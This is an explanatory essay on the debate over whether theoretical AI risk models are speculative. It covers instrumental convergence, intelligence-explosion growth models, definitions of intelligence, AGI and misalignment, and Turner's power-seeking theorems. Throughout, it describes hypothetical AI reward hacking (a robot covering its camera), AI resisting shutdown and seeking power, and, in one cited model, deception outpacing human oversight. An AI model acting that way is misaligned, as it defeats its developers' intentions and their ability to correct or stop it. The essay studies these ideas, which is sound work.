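# The criticism that theoretical AI risk models are speculative and disconnected from engineering

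## What the models are and what the critics say

Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. At the extreme, they warn of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's future prospects. Nobody has observed such an event, so the case for it rests largely on theoretical risk models: theorems, equations and numbered chains of premises that lead from assumptions about AI to a catastrophic outcome. Critics reply that these models are speculative and of little use to people who build AI systems. The dispute has reached governments. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, spoke of the "risk of extinction from AI" in the European Parliament in September 2023, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026)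 recount in a critical review of the literature.

### The basic concepts

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary office robot that cleans up messes with ordinary cleaning tools, an example that can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The robot is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions over time in ways that an observer can describe as pursuing goals. Its developers cannot write down every correct movement in advance, so they write a reward function, a rule that gives each state or outcome a number, such as one point for every minute in which the robot's camera registers no mess. In training, the robot tries out actions, and an algorithm adjusts its software so that high-scoring actions become more frequent.

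Developers might want a robot to clean an office but reward it for a camera image without mess. The robot could then get the full reward by covering its camera or throwing a sheet over a spill. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task. The robot might also knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster and the reward function doesn't account for vases. Both are cases of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want.

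A misaligned AI system in an office might break a vase. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes a passage in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, concludes that an AI system whose objectives leave out part of what people want will probably end up with incentives that conflict catastrophically with theirs. Most of the dispute is about how one gets from small accidents to catastrophe.

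### Four kinds of model

Theorems about goal-directed agents assume that an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and that it picks the action with the highest expected number. The theorist then asks what such agents have in common, whatever their utility functions. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, illustrates the best-known answer with a chess-playing robot. A robot without power can't play chess, so a robot whose goal is good chess has a reason to keep itself running. This reasoning doesn't depend on facts about hardware or training methods, so it can apply to many kinds of systems. But it applies only to systems that fit the assumptions, and whether real ones do has to be shown separately.

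Growth equations model the speed of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI so effectively that progress keeps accelerating. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the question with a nuclear pile, where the chain reaction grows or dies out depending on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If each AI improvement similarly makes possible another k times as large, all the gains together never exceed twice the first when k is 0.5, but the fiftieth gain is more than a hundred times the first when k is 1.1. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he does not mean the pile as an argument by analogy, and nobody has measured k for AI research as Enrico Fermi's team could for uranium in 1942.

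To build a chain of probabilities, an author splits a catastrophe into steps, estimates how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the estimates. If the chance that someone builds a sufficiently capable AI is 80%, the chance that it is then misaligned is 50%, and the chance that people then fail to stop it is 25%, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A sceptic who lowers the last estimate to 2.5% gets 1%. A single chain also leaves out every other route to disaster. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports that several authors therefore prefer fault trees, diagrams that separate the many possible paths and show which assumptions most affect the result.

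Impossibility proofs set limits on what anyone can guarantee. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem, a classic result of computer science, to show that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of alignment. If a perfect checker existed, we could take any program and attach a well-behaved model that starts only when the program finishes. The combination would behave well if the program finished. If the program ran forever, the combination would never produce anything, which we assume counts as failing the standard. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether the program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved no general method can determine. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses a similar argument to conclude that containment is incomputable. Brcic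 and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort such theorems into five groups and conclude that the deductive ones rule out 100% guarantees of security. However, a proof that no method works for every program leaves open whether some method works for the particular program an engineer cares about.

### Three charges that critics run together

The word "speculative" covers at least three complaints: that the terms are loose, that nobody can test the claims, and that the results give engineers nothing to act on.

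*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a reply to Omohundro from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, is an example of a complaint about loose terms. It argues that a chess program has a goal only relative to its search space, the set of positions and moves that its designers defined. Stopping someone from pulling the plug is not a move in that space, so more computing power will never lead the program to it. The word "goal" had been used both for conventional chess programs and for machines whose designers reward them for results in the physical world. The reply seems right about the chess programs, but it has less force against the other machines, which are what Omohundro had in mind.

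Bareis and colleagues hold that existential-risk scenarios "can neither be proven or disproven" and that readers can judge only their plausibility. This is true of extinction itself, which no one can test by experiment, but it is too strong for the steps before it, which researchers can study. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates mechanisms that researchers have already observed from plausible extrapolations and from the existential outcomes themselves.

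The bluntest version of the complaint about usefulness is in *AI Risk and Engineering Practice*, an unsigned 2023 blog post. Its author had looked for a precise account of how an AI system fails and found none, and asked why so few writers on AI risk drew on what is known about failures in reactors, aircraft and spacecraft.

Not all of these charges apply to every model. The theorem of Melo and colleagues has exact terms and needs no experiment, because anyone competent can check the proof. Yet an engineer who has to certify one particular model learns almost nothing from it. Melo and colleagues do conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture and force the system to halt after finitely many steps, but the theorem does not show which architecture to choose. Omohundro's chess robot has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. His claim covers almost every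 "sufficiently powerful" system, and he does not define that threshold. Still, it gives engineers the definite task of building a machine that lets people switch it off, and it suggests an obvious experiment. The loose terms can spoil that experiment, though, because if the robot lets itself be unplugged, a defender can always answer that it was not powerful enough. This is probably why critics so often make the complaints together.

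### From Good to Cowen, 1965–2023

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good thought the explosion was unquestionable, but formal work on it came slowly. Yudkowsky quotes a 2010 survey by Anders Sandberg that still found a "notable lack of models" of how one could occur.

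Steve Omohundro shifted attention from speed to motive. In a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008, transcribed as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he warned that even a chess robot would resist being turned off. He based the warning partly on an argument about consistent preferences. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. The expected utility theorem, from the foundations of economics, generalises the point by showing that an agent that does not act as if it maximised some expected utility is open to losses that bring it no benefit. A machine that can rewrite itself therefore has an incentive to remove such flaws. It also has reason to resist shutdown, acquire resources, and protect its utility function, since a successor with a different one would work towards something else. The theorem is mathematics,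 but the claims about what a self-improving machine would find worth doing are informal arguments.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, help achieve most final goals. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge.

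People who shared the worry also raised objections. On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI met Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements and an edited transcript. Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy while it can get smiles only from them, then covers the universe in smiley faces once it can produce smiles directly. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei thought its model of the world was too brittle to be believable. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between a smile and happiness perfectly well. He said the programmers would be the ones in error, because they had learned nothing from 10,000 good results about what the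 system was pursuing.

Much of the rest of MIRI's transcript is about method. Yudkowsky wanted something close to mathematical proof at the core of any self-modifying system, while Steinhardt expected the complexity of real AI to push safety work towards statistical guarantees. They discussed a shutdown button as an example. Steinhardt proposed a program that halts whenever a certain input turns to one. Yudkowsky objected that this was a fact about the computer, whereas he wanted an agent that reasons about consequences and still does not block the button. Steinhardt replied that the phrase "rational agent" carried strong assumptions about what an AI would look like, which he did not share. He granted that the problem was real but thought that several others had to come first. The complaints about loose terms and about usefulness were thus both raised in 2013, among people who took the danger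 seriously.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014, with its now famous example of a machine that turns the world's resources into paperclips. In Communications of the ACM in 2017, Dubhashi and Lappin wrote that this book and a similar one by the mathematician Olle Häggström showed "a striking lack of engagement with the present state of technology". They added that the case for existential risk seemed to rest on "mere logical possibility". They made an exception for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and Steinhardt had written with four others.

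That paper deliberately set superintelligence aside. Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and they listed five problems that researchers could work on immediately: side effects, reward hacking, supervision that is impractical to give often, safe exploration, and behaviour in conditions unlike those of training. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei still held that the most valuable safety research also helps with today's problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the 2016 paper with having "operationalized" the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. This is only partly right, because the paper turned the vase and the covered camera into research problems but did not advance the argument that such failures could lead to catastrophe.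 Its treatment of everyday failures also needed more work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the paper's definitions with real-world cases and finds aspects of the cases that they do not adequately address.

The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known complaint about missing models in a Marginal Revolution post, *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023). He had looked for a refereed paper in a leading journal with a formal model showing that the risk is high, had asked people who ought to know, and had found none. He added that this did not make the claims wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander objected to a related argument of Cowen's, saying that total uncertainty about AI is no reason to expect that all will be well. His objection is correct but does not provide the model Cowen asked for. The discussion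 *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* describes a model built by one reader, in which alignment improves at first and then collapses when AI's skill at deception overtakes human oversight. The model made the argument precise but added no data, and Cowen and the reader agreed that it was not actual evidence.

### Who makes the criticism today

Engineers mostly want better models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticizes existing safety tests for ignoring the likelihood and severity of harm, the two quantities that risk management is based on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop about applying probabilistic risk assessment to AI. This method combines failure rates to calculate the probability of an accident.

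The philosopher David Thorstad, whose work Bareis and colleagues discuss, argues that physical limits and falling research productivity weaken the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

Bareis and colleagues, who come from the social study of technology, want to redirect regulators' attention to how AI is embedded in society now. In 81 peer-reviewed papers they found "artificial general intelligence" ill-defined throughout, probability figures that make their authors seem authoritative, and almost nothing about chips, money or institutions. Their sample leaves out preprints and company reports, where much of the experimental work appears, so it is better evidence about the academic debate than about the whole field. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reaches a similar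 priority for a different reason, arguing that the problem is real but can wait. It based this partly on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, which is no longer true. Brookings also discloses that Meta is a donor.

Executives and investors, who have money at stake, are divided. The investor Marc Andreessen demands a testable hypothesis and, as *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument, concludes that fears of uncontrollable superintelligence are unfounded speculation. Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, warns of catastrophe. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites the 2013 conversation as evidence that Amodei's concern is older than his company. The conversation is good evidence of that. In it, Amodei also tells Yudkowsky that an AI's safety may go together with its working at all.

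## Whether the key terms are well defined

An argument about AI risk can fail because a word changes meaning partway through (equivocation), even if every sentence is true on some reading. Vagueness alone is less serious, because it does no harm unless the argument depends on the vague part of a word's meaning. The most important terms in theoretical risk models are "intelligence", "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "goal", "optimizer" and "misaligned". Some of these have exact definitions, but fewer have the operational definitions that engineers need, which specify how to measure the thing defined.

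### Intelligence

The most exact definition comes from Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they compared definitions by psychologists and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

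- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives its next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
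- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

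IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It plays chess superbly, but chess has little weight because it is only one environment and a fairly complex one, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which action produced the most reward after each observation ranks higher. Most people would accept that as a ranking of general intelligence.

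However, nobody can compute Υ. To know K(μ), one has to show that no shorter program would do, and some shorter programs may run for years without revealing whether they will ever stop, which is Turing's halting problem again. Legg and Hutter admit this and answer that a definition is not a test. They compare Υ with randomness, since mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity that would let a program compress it. Nobody can check that in full, so statisticians look for a long list of particular regularities. If that list were the definition, someone could build a regular sequence that passed every test on it, and the sequence would count as random. This defends the definition well, but statisticians have practical tests and the users of Υ had none in 2007. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to approximate the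 measure and wrote that building a practical test from it is "not straightforward".

The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without this restriction, any fixed rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, however stupid, can score close to the maximum on some reference machine. Such a machine puts most of the weight on a world that gives normal rewards while the agent obeys the rule and no reward ever again once it disobeys. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine, can score close to the minimum on a machine of this kind. These machines are contrived, but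 nobody has found a principled way to exclude them, and Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but objects to the weights for another reason, rejecting Occam's razor as their basis.

Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence is exact, but an engineer cannot use it to measure a given system's intelligence. They remark that human brains specialise in processing input from human senses, and that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. This matters for risk models because "superintelligent" is supposed to mean far above the human level, and nobody knows what the human level is on this scale.

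In practice, writers rely on informal meanings, which can shift within an argument. Suppose an AI system scores higher than people on a set of exams. Someone calls it more intelligent than people and concludes that it would outwit anyone who tried to control it. The word "intelligent" first means good at exams, and then means good at reaching goals in untested situations. The conclusion may still be true, but the exam results do not establish it.

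### Artificial general intelligence

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that AGI is an incoherent concept. He holds that no machine's intelligence could be completely general, and that people who talk about AGI also assume, without argument, that it would have humanlike goals and almost unlimited power over the physical world.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the AI debate has largely ignored the definition of general intelligence used in psychometrics, the science of mental testing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g. This answers the charge that "general intelligence" means nothing. But g describes how scores vary together among people, so a machine that scores high on some of the tests may not do well on the rest.

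*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The co-authors include Omohundro and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of inflated claims about AI. The paper divides intelligence into ten abilities, following a theory of human cognition widely used in psychology, and gives each 10% of the total score. Anyone can grade a system by hand on the tasks described in the paper. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning, and zero for storing new long-term memories. For example, it could not remember the plot of a film from the week before.

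Mueller's charge of incoherence does not apply to this definition, which requires the breadth of an educated person, not unlimited breadth. The rest of his objection still applies to anyone who infers from the score that a system has desires or controls factories or armies, since the ten abilities include neither.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% for speed earns nine points towards AGI even if it forgets everything between sessions, and Reynolds doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this, writing that a system with 90% overall and no memory would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", that other weights would be reasonable, and that the total could mislead. The objection affects the partial scores but not the definition, because a system has to pass everything to reach 100%,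 whatever the weights. A harder case is a well-educated blind person, who could not earn the ten points for visual processing and so would fall short of AGI. The definition therefore describes one broad human profile and cannot be a necessary condition for general intelligence.

Others define AGI differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used the term for systems that do scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered a definition based on $100 billion in profit. These differences can undermine the argument that AGI is near, that AGI can do AI research without people, and that an intelligence explosion is therefore near. The first premise might rest on progress towards the level of an educated adult, but most educated adults cannot do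 AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can run the whole of AI research. They add that some strategically important kinds of AI, including systems that can carry out major cyberattacks, could arrive before or after AGI. A risk model that depends on one of those abilities would be clearer if it named the ability instead of using the term "AGI".

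### Goals and optimizers

Legg and Hutter's framework also defines an agent's goal exactly, as collecting as much reward as possible. This is convenient because researchers can change the task by changing what earns reward, without describing the task in language. This meaning fits a theoretical agent, whose goal is part of its definition, better than it fits a trained system.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how difficult it is to say what an agent's goal is. Researchers trained an agent in a game where it had to open chests with keys. When they put it in levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. One could defensibly say that its goal was to open chests, because the researchers rewarded that in training, or to collect keys, because that is what it did. A third candidate would be something inside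 the network that steers its choices, which researchers would have to examine the network to find.

Arguments go wrong when they switch between these meanings. Reinforcement learning algorithms adjust a system so that it gets more reward, but they can do this without the system ever representing the reward or choosing actions for its sake. Restating this description of the algorithm as "the system's goal is reward" makes it seem to follow that a clever enough system would seize control of whatever gives out the reward. Some systems may well learn to pursue reward itself, but that is a claim about what training produces, and it needs separate evidence. The Utrecht reply to Omohundro made a similar point about chess programs, whose "goal" exists only within a set of legal moves.

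"Optimizer" also has a strict definition that is often hard to apply to large neural networks. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Deep Blue clearly qualifies, because it examines chess positions and scores them. A table that lists the best move for every position would play just as well, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. It is often hard to tell whether a large neural network is more like Deep Blue or more like the table, and observing its behaviour is not enough to find out.

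The training algorithm, by contrast, is indisputably an optimizer. An argument can therefore start from the heavy optimization in training and conclude that the trained system is itself a powerful optimizer that will push some quantity to an extreme, even though the premise was only about the training process. In the discussion of *Dreams of AI alignment*, a 2024 post by the AI researcher Alex Turner, one participant listed what the word "optimization" conceals: which feedback loop raises the quantity, in what contexts the loop runs, whether its effect changes from one round to the next, and what else it does. Someone who can give these details for a particular system has little need for the word.

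### Misalignment

Thorstad compares several definitions of misalignment. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that results from problems with a system's objectives. Leonard Dung calls a model aligned if its goals, values or objective function correspond to what its designers want, and misaligned otherwise.

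These definitions agree about the robot that covers its camera but differ on other cases. Suppose a criminal gang builds an AI system to rob pensioners, and it does so exactly as planned. Ngo and Bales would have to call its goals misaligned. On Dung's definition the system is aligned, and on Carlsmith's it has not behaved in a misaligned way, because the gang intended the robberies. Or suppose a system has a dreadful goal but never gets a chance to act on it. Ngo and Bales would call it misaligned, and so would Dung unless its designers wanted that goal, but it has shown no misaligned behaviour. An engineer can observe behaviour but has to infer goals, so the choice of definition also determines what would count as evidence of misalignment.

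Thorstad says the definitions share the idea of goals or behaviour that people did not intend or would not want. He then describes a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned by definition, since its goal is not quite what anyone wants, but it is hard to see why it would be dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cup should be worth 1 point and the system gives it 1.01. A system with the right values would not trade human control of the world for all the tea it could ever serve. The flawed system would make that trade only if the correct value of the tea were at least about 99% of the value of human control, so in any realistic case it would just recommend green tea a little too often.

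The example would be less comforting if the error grew with scale. Designers might want the value of tea to level off once everyone has had enough, while the system keeps counting every cup in full. With enough cups, tea could then outweigh anything else. Thorstad describes a similar failure, "rapid swamping", in which a system values some achievable goal so strongly that the goal outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. He also describes "catastrophic underweighting", in which a system gives that harm far too little weight. An argument for catastrophe needs misalignment of one of these kinds, or something equally severe.

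Readers can easily miss a shift between the mild and severe senses of "misaligned". A writer might list many real examples of mildly misaligned systems, such as the key collector, and then say that misaligned systems would disempower humanity, a prediction that requires severe misalignment. Thorstad accepts that mild misalignment will occur and sometimes escape detection, but he finds no good argument that it will become that severe. As part of his case, he asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused. The refusal shows that a system can recognise a monstrous plan when asked about it, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do when acting on its own.

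According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, people who work on AI safety now use "alignment" in several ways, but the term originally meant the hard technical problem of building a system whose aims match its users' so closely that they can delegate work to it without fear that it will turn on them. This history adds to the confusion, because readers who learned the original sense will take "misaligned" to mean "not safe to trust", and that description doesn't fit the green tea system.

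### Names that assume the conclusion

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that AI researchers were misleading themselves with the names in their own programs. Mitchell (2021) quotes the key passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. A programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question", McDermott wrote, because the programmer has yet to show that the loop understands anything. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead, to see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. Mitchell extends the warning to the names of tests. When programs beat people on a test called General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines announced that machines had surpassed humans at understanding language, although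 the test covered only a narrow version of that skill.

McDermott warned about researchers who claimed too much for their programs, and Turner applied the same warning to people who fear AI. His list of misleading words includes "reward", "agent", "optimal", "objective" and "power-seeking", which has a narrower meaning in theorems than in everyday speech. "Reward" suggests something the system likes and will seek out, whereas "reinforcement" suggests a process that happens to the system. Turner estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours of work because of such words. He also says that much of the case for AI accident risk comes down to "a set of subtle ...".

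The claim that these words mislead is separate from the claim that the case for risk depends on them. Many of the people who replied to Turner agreed with the first, but several did not accept the second, stronger claim, and Turner said he had not written the post to support it. One participant said that an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra relies heavily on the word "reward", and that without the word it is harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals that a system might learn. Another disagreed. He or she tried McDermott's remedy, replacing "reward" with a long phrase for whatever led to reinforcement in training, and thought the argument still held. Both participants may be right, because the steps of an argument can still hold after a term is replaced even if its starting point becomes less plausible.

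Sceptics have wishful mnemonics too. Calling an AI system a "tool" suggests that it stays where it is put and does nothing until someone uses it. The two sides disagree about whether that is true of particular systems. Experimenters face the same choice when they decide whether to label a result "scheming".

### How many experts know the terms

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. Of those who answered, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract understates this result when it says that only 21% "had heard of" the term, since by Field's own figures at least 37% knew a little or more about it. "Scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, was unfamiliar to 58%, and a third were unfamiliar with the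 alignment problem.

These figures are less damning than they look. In the same survey, 41% of respondents were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning, so specialists evidently do not know all the terms of their own subject either. The safety researchers knew the machine learning terms slightly less well than the other respondents did, but there were at most about ten safety researchers, and most came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study.

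The respondents who knew least about the safety terms were also the least worried. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that people overstate catastrophic risks was also weak, at −0.23. Field also found that 51% of respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. Many of them must have known or accepted the idea without knowing its name, so teaching people the terms would probably change fewer minds than Field hopes.

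### When rough terms are good enough

Defenders of the field can reply that young sciences usually begin with rough terms and refine them through use. One participant in the discussion of *Dreams of AI alignment* wrote, "We don't have good definitions of mind-type things yet," and warned that a premature definition can hide this. Replacing "agent" with "trained by reinforcement learning" would be precise but would not capture what people were trying to describe. Another participant argued that researchers often use a word correctly before they can define it, and that the definitions they attempt often don't match their usage.

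The history of science supports this up to a point. People built thermometers long before physicists could explain what temperature was. The rough concept was good enough because different thermometers could give conflicting readings, which showed where an instrument or an idea needed correction. A rough term therefore needs clear cases that people on both sides accept, and there must be a way to correct it other than further discussion. "Reward hacking" meets both conditions, since nobody disputes that the robot with the covered camera is an example, and developers can check whether a change in the reward stops it. The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues is on its way to meeting them, since its weights are explicit enough for Reynolds to object to them.

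"Misaligned" is well defined for small failures but not yet for severe ones, because there is no agreed way to measure how far a system's values are from the point at which it would disempower people. The clear cases therefore don't make arguments that depend on that distance more credible.

Until better definitions exist, the most practical advice in the discussion of Turner's post is to ask for an example and work through the argument with it. If someone says that unbounded optimization leads to world takeover, the example might be an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible and turns every available resource into shoes. A critic can then ask what kind of training would make a system want that, or whether other things would stay equal while it gathered resources.

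## What the theorems about power and shutdown prove

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental values would increase an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Power is the usual example, since an agent with resources, information and a working power supply can do more to achieve nearly any goal.

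Thorstad separates three claims that the thesis can stand for, from weakest to strongest:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

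Thorstad uses money as an example. It would help with many of his goals, and he likes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for existential catastrophe, such as Joe Carlsmith's chain of premises, needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which nobody has proved, although several people have proved something weaker.

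### Turner's theorem

The best-known result comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They asked whether worries about power-seeking AI have a basis other than a habit of imagining machines as people.

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Each process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward function over the states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total discounted reward.

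Imagine a robot at a fork. The left path leads to a shutdown state, which it can never leave. The right path leads to a hall with nine doors, and behind each door is a state in which the robot then stays for good. Most people would say that the robot has more power in the hall than in the shutdown state. Turner and colleagues turn this intuition into a number by asking how well an agent could do, on average, at goals drawn at random:

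POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state whose power we want to know.
- V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from s onwards.
- R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and cannot change it.
- The average covers the reward functions that a chosen probability distribution can produce.
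- The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose we draw each state's reward independently, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. In the shutdown state, the robot collects the same reward forever, so the formula reduces to that reward, which averages 0.5. From the hall, the robot can choose the best of nine rewards, which averages 0.9. The hall therefore has more POWER.

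Suppose the robot maximises its average reward over an endless future, so that one step in the hall makes no difference. An optimal robot will then turn right unless shutdown has the highest reward of the ten final states. All ten rewards come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and the robot will stay on in 90% of draws. With 99 doors, it would stay on in 99%.

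Turner and colleagues count rearrangements of rewards so that their theorem doesn't depend on one distribution. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different rewards to ten final states, and shutdown, one of those states, has the highest reward in exactly a tenth of them. They say that "most" reward functions favour an action if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative. Each rearrangement counts once, however likely anyone is to build an agent with those rewards.

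The general theorem also covers environments with chance events and many steps. It applies when relabelling some states would turn the set of long-run possibilities after one choice into part of the larger set after another. Shutdown easily meets this condition because it is a single possibility. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost gets one "game over" screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even those unrelated to the game's usual score.

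The result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to more POWER than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because seeking power there is a detour. They note that the theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment and an optimal policy, which even superhuman systems rarely have. They also say it does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, though they "conjecture" that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

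### What training does to the 90%

Developers do not choose reward functions by shuffling numbers. To see how much this matters, suppose that training adds a fixed bonus to the reward for shutdown and leaves the rewards behind the nine doors unchanged. A negative bonus could represent training that punishes a robot for stopping before it finishes a task. The bonus sizes are invented, but the percentages follow from them.

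| Bonus for shutdown | Draws that favour staying on |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 99.99% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 0% |

Adding doors makes little difference. With a bonus of 0.5, going from nine doors to 999 raises the figure from 40% to just under 50%, and with a bonus of 1 it stays at zero however many doors there are. The theorem remains true in every row, since nine tenths of the rearrangements still favour staying on, but it is no longer a guide to what the robot will do.

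Thorstad makes this objection without the arithmetic. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers on paper, but that doesn't show that he might easily have grown up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but still doesn't show that he might easily have grown up to favour it. Rearrangements are evidence about an agent only if its training could easily have produced them.

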